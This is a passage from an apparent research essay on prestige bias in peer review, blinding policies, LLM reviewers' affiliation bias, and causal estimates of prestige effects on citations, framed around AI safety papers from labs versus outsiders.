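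Snodgrass describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which 68 volunteer reviewers from two psychology journals rated a manuscript. Attributing it to a prestigious university or an obscure college made no significant difference to any rating. However, the reviewers thought it more innovative and publishable when its fictitious author cited three forthcoming papers as his own than when he cited them as someone else's. They may have responded to signs that the author was productive while ignoring where he worked.

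A trial at a paediatrics journal found the opposite of the usual bias. Authors with more previous publications got better scores from reviewers who couldn't see their names, but there was little sign of this among reviewers who could. The trial covered only 57 manuscripts, so the result could be a fluke. But it gives some reason to think that experienced authors' papers were better, and perhaps that reviewers who knew who the authors were tried not to favour them.

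Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, had reviewers judge 530 conference submissions both with and without authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured papers with senior co-authors, but also papers whose first authors were PhD students, so prestige doesn't explain the whole pattern. The two kinds of review agreed on only 40 per cent of the top-rated submissions, partly because both were noisy.

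This experiment also tested whether names helped reviewers choose better work. Neither system's ratings predicted how good the accepted talks were. Both predicted eventual publication about equally well, although single-blind review should have had an advantage because publication may itself depend partly on the author's name. If names added much useful evidence, the reviewers who saw them should have predicted better. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it counts against the idea that single-blind reviewers mostly make good use of what they know about authors.

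### Why the results differ so much

Percentage-point gaps are misleading when some papers are near the acceptance line and others are far from it. Odds make the comparison easier, so the table below uses them. A value above 1 means the prestigious name helped. Tomkins and colleagues calculated the orthopaedics and economics figures on this scale.

| Experiment | Comparison | Odds of a favourable verdict multiplied by |
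|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate or no name | 3.2 |
| Orthopaedics paper | Two past presidents of the profession's academy or no names | 3.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top company | 2.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Famous author | 1.6 |
| Tomkins and colleagues | Top university | 1.6 |
| Blank | Top-50 institution | 1.0 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | High-status or lower-status American university | Between 0.7 and 1.35 |

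The author's fame seems to explain much of the spread in effects. The two largest effects come from individuals almost every reviewer would recognise, and the smallest come from universities. This makes some sense, because reviewers can connect a laureate's name to one person's record, while a university employs people of very different ability. Huber and colleagues kept the university the same and still found a huge gap. The WSDM company result is the main exception, but its interval is wide, and noise in the blind scores has probably inflated the estimate.

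If this is right, a safety paper by a famous researcher at a lab should benefit more from the researcher's name than from the lab's. But none of the experiments separated the two effects for AI companies.

The length of the text doesn't explain the pattern well. An abstract gives less evidence than a full paper, so a sensible reader would rely more on the name when judging an abstract. Yet the abstract survey found almost no effect, while the reviewers of Smith's paper had the whole manuscript. Names may also influence reviewers of abstracts more when the decision is real. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) examined submissions to the American Heart Association's annual meeting, which began hiding authors' identities partway through a five-year period. According to Nielsen and colleagues, prestigious American institutions had a larger advantage over other American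 institutions when reviewers could see names. But the study compared different years, so other changes might have contributed.

Differences between fields don't seem to be the main explanation either. Blank studied economists and Huber and colleagues studied finance researchers, who work in a neighbouring field. Nielsen and colleagues found no consistent effect in any of six disciplines. We can't rule out field differences, because the experiments also differ in nearly every other way.

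Chance and the choice of paper matter more than the table suggests. The two largest estimates each come from a single manuscript. The effect of the same change in odds also varies with the quality of the paper. Multiplying the odds of avoiding rejection by 3.2 raises a paper's chance from 52 to 77 per cent, but it raises a very weak paper's chance only from 5 to 14 per cent.

The results for universities may not conflict. The WSDM interval starts at 1.09 and the abstract survey doesn't rule out an effect of 1.35, so a true effect of about 1.2 would fit both. The comparison is rough because recommending a paper isn't the same as wanting to read it.

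Experts in AI safety often disagree about anonymous proposals, so many submissions are probably borderline. The laureate experiment shows how much an author's name can change the verdict on such a paper, but it would be a mistake to treat its 43-point difference as the usual advantage of a lab paper.

### AI reviewers and invented affiliations

AI models make these experiments much easier to run, because the same model can review one paper thousands of times without remembering it. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both editor and reviewer. They gave it ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, each attributed to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or two little-known public universities nearby. The experiment produced 402,500 responses.

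The model correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers, so Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Removing the name from a paper may not hide who wrote it if the paper, or news coverage of it, was in the model's training data.

The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, reports small effects. The model scored the quality of papers from the less prestigious universities about 1 per cent lower when acting as editor and 0.6 per cent lower when acting as reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it survived a correction for the number of tests. The reviewer's rejection rate rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, but this increase was barely significant, and the effect on rejection by the editor was indistinguishable from zero. Women's rejection penalty, compared with men at the same kind of university,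 was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less prestigious universities than at the famous ones, and this difference also survived correction.

Rejection was rare partly because the papers were already good enough for a leading journal. But the less prestigious affiliations raised even the odds of rejection by a factor of only about 1.08, much less than the effects at WSDM. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers but didn't test any, and they had no human reviewers judge the same manuscripts.

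They also argue that prestige carried no extra information about the work, because the content was identical. That's true inside the experiment, but the model couldn't detect that the affiliations were invented. Its verdicts could have reflected accurate information about the universities.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 machine learning papers submitted to the 2025 ICLR conference. They attributed each paper to eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and compared the models' ratings. The ratings were usually the same, but every model favoured the highly ranked universities overall. On accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini rated the paper higher under the highly ranked university in 15.3 per cent of comparisons and under the lower-ranked one in 6.2 per cent, and the rest were ties.

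The preference was clearer in the probabilities the models assigned to each possible rating. Ministral 8B, a small open model, gave accepted papers a higher final rating under the more prestigious affiliation in only 4.3 per cent of comparisons, but its probability-weighted rating was higher in 68.6 per cent. The second figure counts differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so it shows that the model leaned in a consistent direction but gives little indication of how strongly.

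Some of the written reviews mentioned the affiliation. In one, Google's Gemini wrote that an address at the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". The lower-ranked universities included some in Nigeria and Ethiopia, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched the authors' names to the country. Some of the measured bias may therefore concern nationality instead of prestige.

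Changing the author's record had larger effects. All nine models more often gave higher ratings to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and nearly all preferred a senior researcher to an undergraduate. This resembles the human experiments, where personal fame mattered more than the institution. But both audits mainly used universities as affiliations, so we can't tell from them how a model would treat a paper labelled as coming from Anthropic or OpenAI.

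### Prestige in AI search

None of the human experiments above used alignment papers. The nearest evidence on alignment papers concerns AI models recommending what to read. A reader who asks a chatbot for the best paper on a topic may never see the others. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and ten candidate papers, and asked each model to recommend one. They swapped the venues, citation counts, affiliations and author statistics of high- and low-status papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same.

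The recommendation changed in 39.2 per cent of cases, but some would have changed even with identical information, because each prompt ran only once at settings that leave some randomness in the answer. The share of recommendations going to each group of papers is a clearer measure of bias. The originally high-status papers received 52.1 per cent of recommendations with their true details and 32.5 per cent after the exchange, a fall that randomness alone wouldn't be expected to produce.

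In a second test, Jinadu and colleagues gave middling papers inflated credentials. The models chose these papers 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 25.6 per cent, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than expected. The models responded to swapped credentials, but adding prestige to a paper helped it little on average.

In a separate pilot with three small open models, venue seemed to matter most, followed by the authors' h-indices, which measure how many well-cited papers each has written. Affiliation had almost no additional effect once the models could see the other details. This is some evidence against a strong lab-brand effect in AI search, but the pilot didn't include the larger commercial models. The models may also have learned in training to associate a lab's best-known papers with its name, and changing the details in the prompt wouldn't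 remove that association.

Telling the models to ignore prestige worked only partly. A strongly worded instruction cut the rate of changed recommendations from 44.2 to 31.4 per cent. It reduced mentions of prestige much more, from 31.6 to 7.6 per cent of explanations. A milder instruction slightly increased the rate of changed recommendations for the three commercial models as a group. It told them to disregard fame, institutions and citations but didn't mention the venue, the strongest influence in the pilot.

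One of the 25 topics was the alignment of language models, where the recommendation changed in 27.3 per cent of cases. This was the second-lowest rate, compared with 57.8 per cent for text summarisation. The alignment result is based on only ten questions, and nobody knows how many of those changes would have happened if the models had answered the same prompt twice.

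## What hiding the author's name achieves, and where it fails

Hiding authors' names is meant to stop them from swaying reviewers. But reviewers may work out who wrote a paper anyway, and they lose information that some of them would have used well. So a blinding policy needs evidence that it works, in addition to evidence that names matter.

### ICLR's switch to double-blind review

ICLR showed reviewers the authors' names in 2017 and began hiding them in 2018. It also publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so outsiders can compare the two systems. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) compared them using 5,027 submissions from 2017 to 2020. They measured a paper's prestige by the average number of citations its authors had when they submitted it.

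Sun and colleagues split each year's papers into thirds by prestige. Scores for the most prestigious third fell significantly between 2017 and 2018, while scores for the other two thirds didn't change significantly. No group's scores changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, when both rounds were double-blind. The lower scores didn't significantly change which papers were accepted, probably because many of the top authors' papers were good enough without the extra points. The threshold for acceptance was also low, since the analysis counted workshop invitations as acceptances and about half of all papers were accepted.

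This is weaker evidence of reduced bias than it seems, because a significant fall in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the two changes differ. Sun and colleagues also ran a regression that tests the difference directly. It implies that scores fell by about 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for the most prestigious authors and 0.20 for the least prestigious. The 0.10 difference could easily be chance (p = 0.68), and it is small next to the 0.92-point gap between the most and least prestigious authors in 2017. The estimate is so imprecise that blinding could have halved that gap or widened it. Sun and colleagues reply that a linear model can miss an effect confined to the most prestigious authors.

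The design is also limited because whether reviewers saw names depended on the year rather than on random assignment. Anything else that changed between 2017 and 2018, such as the reviewers or the kinds of people who submitted, could have moved the scores. The stable scores from 2018 to 2019 are reassuring, but they can't show what would have happened in 2018 under the old policy.

Sun and colleagues also found that papers ICLR rejected in 2017, under single-blind review, had more citations two years after publication than papers it rejected in 2018, under double-blind review. They take this as a sign that double-blind reviewers were better at identifying weak work.

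Citations are a doubtful measure here, partly because authors began posting their papers later. In 2017 only 12 per cent of papers first appeared after the decision, compared with 55 per cent in 2018. Only a paper posted early can find readers before anyone knows that ICLR rejected it. The drop in citations was especially clear among the 2018 papers posted after the decision. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better anonymity, but lost publicity would produce the same pattern. They also concede that blind reviewers may have been harsher on novel work, which tends to gather citations slowly. However, if blinding had led to more rejections of famous authors, their names should have raised the rejected papers' citations, which would work against the finding.

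Changing the scoring scale may have reduced the effect of prestige more than blinding did. In 2020 ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores. Before the change, a paper ten percentiles lower in prestige was about 3 percentage points less likely to be accepted, and afterwards about 1.8 points (p = 0.029). A coarse scale may leave reviewers less room to favour a paper slightly. However, this is another comparison between years, so it has the same weakness.

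### Different measures of fame, different answers

Sun and colleagues ranked authors by citations, and a different measure might have given a different result. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* covers 2,439 papers that 56 computer systems conferences accepted in 2017. It takes the best-known author on each paper and compares these authors between single-blind and double-blind conferences.

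Authors at single-blind conferences had more earlier publications on average than authors at double-blind conferences (272 against 231), which is what prestige bias would produce. But authors at the double-blind conferences were more prominent by h-index, with an average of 35.8 against 33.4. Both differences are statistically significant and come from the same set of papers.

The likely explanation is that the more competitive conferences also tended to be double-blind, and researchers with highly cited work publish at competitive conferences. Much of the statistical significance disappears once the analysis accounts for similarities between papers at the same conference. The data also don't include rejected papers, so they couldn't have established whether bias existed.

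How prestige is measured would probably matter even more in AI safety. A well-known forum writer may have few citations, and a new employee of a frontier lab has a famous affiliation but no track record. A finding that blinding helped or hurt "prestigious" authors is hard to interpret without knowing which of these people the study counted as prestigious.

### How anonymity leaks

At ICML in 2021, 1,934 of the 5,361 submissions were on arXiv, with authors' names, before review ended. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked reviewers in an anonymous survey whether they had deliberately searched online for a paper assigned to them. Of the 753 who answered, 36 per cent said they had. At EC, a smaller conference on economics and computation, 42 per cent of the 97 respondents said the same.

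Only 16 per cent of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to admit it. But reviewers counted as having searched if they looked up even one of the papers they were reviewing, so the share of reviews affected could be well below 36 per cent.

Some reviewers come across a submission by accident, for instance in a talk or on social media. ICML reviewers had already seen about 8 per cent of the preprints they were assigned. The figure was 10.9 per cent for papers from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7.2 per cent for the rest. Authors at higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post their papers early, so anonymity fails more often for the people whose names would help them. CVPR, a computer vision conference, responded to such leaks by banning authors from advertising their submissions on social media during review.

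A paper's text can reveal who wrote it. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a language model to identify authors from a paper's wording and the names in its reference list. It correctly identified one of the authors from 2,070 candidates for 73 per cent of papers. The first 512 words were enough for over 60 per cent. Self-citations increased accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. An author can write "earlier work showed" instead of "we showed", but leaving out the references would hide what the paper builds on. The candidates had about a hundred papers each on average, so the method would probably do much worse on a newcomer.

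Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only a paper's title, its abstract and five possible authors. The open model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for twenty graduate researchers. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, so something seems to have gone wrong with the human comparison, and it is safer to say that the model did about twice as well as chance. When the other four candidates worked on more closely related topics, the model did no better than chance. Its shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the author 51 per cent of the time, while picking that many names at random would include the author 56 per cent of the time.

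This suggests that an abstract alone may not be enough to tell apart two alignment teams working on the same problem. But Qwen2.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026, and a reviewer could give one of those the whole paper and web access.

Rastogi and colleagues describe an earlier survey of three double-blind conferences, in which 70 to 86 per cent of reviews contained no guess about the authors. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72 to 85 per cent of the time. These figures imply that reviewers correctly named an author in between a tenth and a quarter of all reviews, though some who left the question blank may also have had a good idea who wrote the paper.

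### What early posting does to acceptance

If leaked names help famous authors, posting a preprint before review should help them more than everyone else. Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) found roughly this pattern in about 5,000 ICLR submissions from 2019 and 2020. Papers already on arXiv had a higher acceptance rate than other papers by similarly known authors when those authors were among the best known, and a lower rate when they were among the least known. The pattern in review scores was clearer when reviewers were less confident, which would be expected if unsure reviewers relied on names. But famous authors may post their best papers early, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues make no causal claim.

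Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to control for that difference in quality. They matched each of 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that were on arXiv before the review deadline with a paper that wasn't, using 18 characteristics such as topic, length and the authors' citations. The early papers were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted. But within three years, they had about twice as many citations as their matches, which suggests that they were better in ways the matching didn't account for.

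To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues took the gap in acceptance rates between papers posted early and other papers, then subtracted the gap in how often they became highly cited. If early papers were 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 8 points more likely to be highly cited, this method would attribute 8 points to quality and 2 to early posting. They tried nine definitions of "highly cited". The estimated effect was below 4 points in seven of them and statistically insignificant in four.

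The method assumes that posting early doesn't itself attract citations if both papers are tracked for equally long after they first appear. If early posting does attract citations, perhaps because early papers get credit for an idea, the correction removes too much. Nobody can check this assumption with the available data.

Elazar and colleagues also found no significant difference between groups of authors. In one comparison, without the correction for quality, early posting was associated with a gain of 2 points for the top ten institutions and 12 points for the others. This is the opposite of what prestige bias would produce, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be equal.

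Until January 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics banned authors from posting papers between a month before the submission deadline and the end of review. The evidence gives some support for ending the ban, but a trial that randomly assigned authors to post early or wait would be much more convincing.

### Blinding an alignment paper

Reviewers can often tell where an alignment paper came from without seeing a preprint. If the experiments use an unreleased model, the authors almost certainly work for the company that trained it or have its permission. A training run too expensive for any university also narrows the list of possible authors, and some topics have only a few active teams. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* makes a similar point about biomedical grants, where reviewers recognise applicants in narrow specialities from their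 preliminary data, study design and self-citations. Reviewers can also find names online, because labs publish on their own websites and the Alignment Journal requires a named preprint.

Anthropic's report on the cases in which Claude models broke into other people's computers during cybersecurity tests is a useful example. Suppose the company had submitted it for double-blind review instead of publishing it under its own name. The authors would have had to remove at least the following:

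| Detail | How it identifies Anthropic | What the reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The name Claude | Only Anthropic makes Claude | Comparison with other tests of the same models |
| The search of 481 million transcripts | Few companies have that many | A sense of how rare the incidents were |
| METR's part in finding the fourth case | METR's work with Anthropic is public | An outsider who could confirm the account |
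| The partner that built the tests | The partner's staff know their client | Whether other companies' tests share the fault |
| Who the victims were and when it happened | The victims know whose models did it | A way to judge how serious the harm was |

After redaction, a reviewer learns only that an unnamed company searched an unstated number of logs and found four break-ins by unnamed models. They could criticise the logic of the search but could not judge how much the findings matter. Anyone who follows the field would probably still guess the company from the subject.

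A paper that tests a lie detector on a public model is much easier to blind. Its authors can remove their names and acknowledgements, and refer to their own earlier work as if someone else had done it. They would also have to link to an anonymous copy of their code, since public repositories can also reveal who wrote a paper, as *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021) describes.

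Blinding therefore works best for outsiders and worst for labs, which limits how much it can protect outsiders. A reviewer who favours labs in general doesn't need to know which lab wrote a paper, and can infer from an ordinary budget and a public model that a paper probably came from outside the labs. Hiding names may still conceal which of a lab's employees did the work. That could matter a good deal, because reviewers in the experiments with false or hidden names seemed to respond more to famous people than to famous institutions.

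### Blinding in grant review

In 2020, the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which funds young chemists and life scientists, began hiding applicants' names and institutions in the first stage of its review. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared four years of applications under each system. Before blinding, the foundation invited applicants from the ten most prestigious institutions to submit a full application at 1.6 times the average rate, which fell to 1.2 times afterwards. The rate for applicants from institutions outside the top hundred or so rose from 0.70 to 0.88 times the average. They found no sign of a shift in invitations between men and women.

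Part of this change comes from a higher average invitation rate, which rose from 30 to 42 per cent because the foundation received fewer applications after 2020 but invited about as many people. Applicants from the top ten institutions had about the same chance in both periods, roughly one in two, while the chance for the bottom group rose from about 21 to 37 per cent. Comparing odds allows for the easier competition. The top group's odds of an invitation were about 3.4 times the bottom group's before blinding and about 1.7 times afterwards. The advantage therefore shrank a lot, though a different mix of applicants might explain some of the drop.

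The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran an experiment that focused on race rather than prestige, reported in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021). It used 1,200 real grant applications: 400 from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists with similar applications and 400 from white scientists chosen at random. For each application, three reviewers scored the original and three scored a version without names or institutions, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

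| Applicants | Average score, original | Average score, redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the racial gap, but only by making white applicants' scores worse. The main test, which Nakamura and colleagues preregistered, compared Black applicants with the matched group and wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17). A secondary test using the random group was significant. They reasonably emphasize that both comparisons show the same pattern, but the evidence that redaction affected the groups differently is still modest.

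Redaction may have removed a halo effect favouring well-known scientists and institutions, who are disproportionately white. Or it may have weakened the applications. A leading expert in a technique might leave out the details and rely on reviewers recognising the name, so a redacted proposal would lack information the reviewers need. In that case, the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for blind reviewers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and AI safety funders would face the same doubt if they redacted applications that people had written under their own names.

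Redacting and checking each application took 4 to 12 hours, and reviewers still identified the applicant or research group 22 per cent of the time. These identifications don't seem to explain the weak result, because leaving out those reviews barely changed it.

Differences in ratings can persist even when reviewers don't know who is applying. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied 6,794 anonymous proposals that American researchers sent to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Women were about 15 per cent less likely than men to get a reviewer's second-highest rating and 20 per cent less likely to get the highest. Neither the topic nor the applicant's publication record explained the gap.

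When Kolev and colleagues accounted for word choice, the gap shrank by more than half and was no longer significant. Women used more narrow words, which belong to a particular topic, and fewer broad words, which appear across topics, and reviewers tended to prefer the broad ones. But proposals with many broad words led to fewer publications and grants later, so the reviewers seem to have rewarded style at the expense of substance.

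Lab prestige could still influence reviewers when names are hidden. People who have worked at a lab or been through its fellowship know which problems its staff take seriously and how they describe them. If those staff or their friends review grants, an anonymous proposal that uses the lab's vocabulary may do better than an equally good one from someone who learned the subject alone. Nobody has tested this in AI safety.

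Hubble Space Telescope proposals are often cited as a success for blinding. According to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020), when the telescope's managers began hiding names in 2018, women's success rate (8.7 per cent) overtook men's (8.0 per cent) for the first time in 18 years. That is a small difference in a single round, and it concerns gender, not prestige.

### The case against blinding

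Blinding hides the author's track record. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* points out that reviewers may struggle to judge whether a project is feasible without knowing who will carry it out. This is a bigger problem for grants than for papers, because a proposal has no results to check.

The accuracy lost by hiding names depends on how much they reveal about a paper's quality. In the earlier example, a famous lab's papers were half a point better on average than unknown authors' papers, and the review noise was 3. If half the papers come from each group, a reader's average squared error is 0.75 with names and about 0.78 without them. A second independent blind review reduces the error to about 0.62, so the funder would do better to pay for another review than to reveal the names. But if the two averages were 2 points apart, hiding names would raise the error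 from 0.75 to about 1.2, and a second blind review would only reduce it to about 0.85. Nobody has measured the real difference between labs and outsiders.

Hiding names also makes conflicts of interest harder to see, for instance when the authors' employer sells the model they call safe. Authors could disclose that they work for the developer without saying which company it is. This reveals that the paper comes from a lab, but reviewers can often tell that from the experiments. Organisers who know the names can also keep co-authors from reviewing each other. Friendships are harder to screen for, though a reviewer who doesn't recognise a friend's paper can't favour it out of friendship.

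Strict blinding would require a ban on preprints, which would delay results, including warnings about models already in public use. *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* mentions anonymous preprints as a less strict alternative. Anonymity would mostly hurt newcomers, who may need public credit for a paper to get their next job. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that authors submit their papers under a different title with a reworded abstract, but an AI model with web search could probably still find the preprint.

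Neto (2026), in *Where is double-blind review headed in the age of preprints?*, defends blinding while accepting that it often fails. Neto, an editor-in-chief of the ecology journal *Oikos*, thinks it still reminds reviewers to judge the work instead of the CV, and protects some authors whom nobody recognises. But pretending that anonymity is complete could damage trust in review, so Neto suggests asking reviewers whether they already knew the work. Editors could then compare the verdicts of reviewers who knew it with those of reviewers who didn't. The comparison would be rough, because reviewers who recognise a paper are often those who know its subject best.

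## How much of a citation count is due to prestige

Hiding authors' names can protect a paper from prestige bias only during review. Once the paper is out, anyone deciding whether to cite it can see who wrote it. Funders and employers then often treat its citation count as a measure of quality, so any citations the author's name attracted can also help the author get funding and jobs.

### The gap between company and university papers

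Strauss and colleagues also counted citations to all the generative AI papers from the companies and universities in their study. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half the paper and half its citations. With credit split this way, papers from the five companies averaged 78 citations and papers from the six universities averaged 22.

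| Institution | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 30 |
| Stanford | 828 | 24 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 23 |
| MIT | 607 | 20 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 19 |
| New York University | 411 | 17 |

Microsoft's average is barely higher than the University of Washington's, so being a company can't explain the whole pattern. The three highest averages also come from small sets of papers, where one highly cited paper can change the average a lot. Strauss and colleagues point out that their data are missing the roughly 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on getting language models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480.

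The pattern is similar for safety and reliability research. With the same adjustment for authorship, the companies account for 255 of these papers and the universities for 438, yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all the generative AI papers, company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1 per cent, even after Strauss and colleagues accounted for topic.

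*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* finds that, at ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of papers that acknowledged industry funding reached a high citation rate, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers that acknowledged none. Some papers by companies' own researchers may be in the last group, because those researchers may have no grant to acknowledge.

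Neither gap isolates the effect of prestige, because the companies also hire selectively, can afford larger experiments and study models that many other researchers use. A paper explaining how OpenAI trained a popular model would get many citations even if nobody knew who had written it.

### What a simple comparison measures

An equation like the earlier one for reviewers' scores also works for citations:

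log citations = b × quality + c × prestige + noise,

where b is now the effect of quality and c is the effect of prestige. As before, an analyst who can't observe quality gets a mixture of the two:

c + b × d,

where d is the amount by which quality rises with each step of prestige. If b = 1, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, the apparent effect of prestige is 0.8, but only 0.3 of it is real.

Effects that add on a log scale multiply the citation count, so a paper one step higher in prestige gets about 2.2 times as many citations. Prestige accounts for a factor of 1.35 and quality for a factor of 1.65. Collecting more papers makes the estimate of the total log-scale effect, 0.8, more precise but doesn't help separate prestige from quality.

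Adjusting for blind reviewers' scores removes only part of b × d because the scores are noisy, as they were in the WSDM experiment. The regression then gives c + b × d × (1 − w), where w is the weight the scores should get. With the WSDM value of about 0.55, the apparent effect in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.525, still well above the c of 0.3.

A better approach, as in the experiments on reviewers, is to find cases where prestige differs but the paper doesn't, which makes d zero. But "quality" in this equation means anything about the paper itself that attracts citations, including a fashionable topic. So even with a perfect estimate of c, the citations that remain after removing the effect of prestige wouldn't show whether the paper is correct.

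### The same paper in a better venue

Authors sometimes publish the same paper in two journals, which is ethically dubious but helps show how much of a citation count is due to prestige. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009) found 4,532 pairs of duplicate papers in journals with different impact factors. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers from the previous two years receive in a year.

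The copies in the higher-impact journals averaged 11.9 citations and those in the lower-impact journals averaged 6.33, a ratio of 1.9. Adjusting for field and year reduced the ratio to about 1.65. The higher-impact copy had more citations in 43.6 per cent of pairs, fewer in 22.2 per cent, and the same number in the rest.

This comparison assumes that the two copies are identical. Larivière and Gingras treated papers as duplicates if they had the same title, first author and number of references, and acknowledge that this rule produces some false matches. If authors tend to send the fuller version to the better journal, part of the gap is due to content.

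A more serious problem is that the two copies compete for citations, since a reader who knows both only needs to cite one. Suppose each copy would have received nine citations, but three people who would have cited the copy in the lesser journal cite the other one instead. The counts become 12 and 6, almost exactly the observed averages, although the total is still 18. An ordinary paper has no second copy that could take its citations, so appearing in a lesser journal may reduce its count by much less than half.

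The gap also varies by field. The ratio was nearly three to one in engineering and physics but only 1.14 in chemistry, and there was no difference in mathematics. That would fit Heesen's view that names should matter least in mathematics, but the mathematics result comes from just 74 pairs.

*Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2021) avoids the problem of competing copies by tracking citations to preprints before and after a journal publishes them. Citations from before publication can't be due to the journal, so they indicate how often the paper would be cited without it. The model assumes each paper has its own underlying citation rate, which the journal multiplies after publication. The data cover about 727,000 arXiv preprints that later appeared in print, mostly in physics and mathematics.

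Traag finds that high-impact journals both select papers that would have attracted more citations anyway and increase the citations those papers receive. For condensed matter physics papers published in 2016, *Nature* multiplied the citation rate by 6.0 to 9.9 and *Science* by 7.5 to 12.0. In the model, papers with many citations attract more, so the journal multiplies a paper's total citations by more than it multiplies the citation rate. A *Nature* paper with about 200 citations would have had fewer than ten if it had stayed on arXiv.

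That compares *Nature* with no journal at all, so it includes the benefit of being published in any journal. The evidence that a better journal helps more than a worse one is weaker. The correlation between a journal's impact and its multiplier (both in logs) averaged 0.45, but ranged from 0.06 to 0.79 across fields and years.

The multipliers are probably too high because Traag counted references only in published articles. This leaves out citations from one preprint to another, which presumably make up many of a paper's early citations. The model also gives each journal a single multiplier, although an unknown author may gain more from *Nature* than a famous one. Traag considers it unlikely that peer review improves a paper enough to attract citations, because the text usually changes little.

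Traag's method separates the journal's effect from everything else, but it doesn't separate the author's reputation from the paper's quality, since both contribute to the underlying citation rate. It would also be harder to use in AI safety, because authors often announce that a conference has accepted their paper well before the proceedings appear. Some of the citations from before publication would then already reflect the venue.

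### The same paper when its author becomes more famous

A major appointment raises a scientist's standing but can't change a paper already in print. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied 424 life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a wealthy American research foundation. They paired papers these scientists had published before their appointment with papers by early-career prize winners. Both papers in a pair came from the same journal and year, and their citations had followed nearly the same path until the appointment. About half of the investigators' earlier papers had a close enough match, which gave 3,636 pairs.

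Across all the pairs, the appointment had only a small effect on citations. Papers published in the year before the appointment received about 24 more citations over the next ten years than the matched papers, which averaged 68, an increase of 35 per cent. The graphs for older papers show no gain, though a regression suggests a small one for papers five years old.

Grant's *The HHMI Bump* reports a lower figure from the version published in 2014, in which papers from just before the appointment got 12 per cent more citations than expected. In the 2012 version, papers written after the appointment had the 12 per cent advantage, so it isn't clear how to reconcile the two accounts.

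Azoulay and colleagues think recent papers benefit most because readers are still unsure how good they are. In line with this, the gain was about twice as large in lower-impact journals, and larger for unusually novel papers and for younger or less cited scientists. Azoulay told MIT News that the effect was "much more pronounced" when there was more reason for uncertainty before the prize (*How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*).

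However, the matching is weakest for recent papers, because they have had little time to collect citations. HHMI's selection committee may have picked some scientists for recent work that was about to become highly cited. It would probably rely more on the latest paper when judging a younger scientist, so the larger gain for younger scientists isn't conclusive evidence of a prestige effect.

Azoulay and colleagues also show how much the choice of comparison matters. They compared papers written after the appointment with papers by similarly successful scientists, and found an advantage of about ten citations. The advantage shrank by more than a third when both papers had to come from the same journal, so part of the apparent effect of prestige had been the formula's b × d. But the stricter comparison may also remove some of the prestige effect, since HHMI investigators might find it easier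 to publish in good journals.

This study probably understates how much a famous name helps an unknown author. Everyone in the comparison group had won a prestigious prize, so the appointment made already eminent scientists only slightly more eminent.

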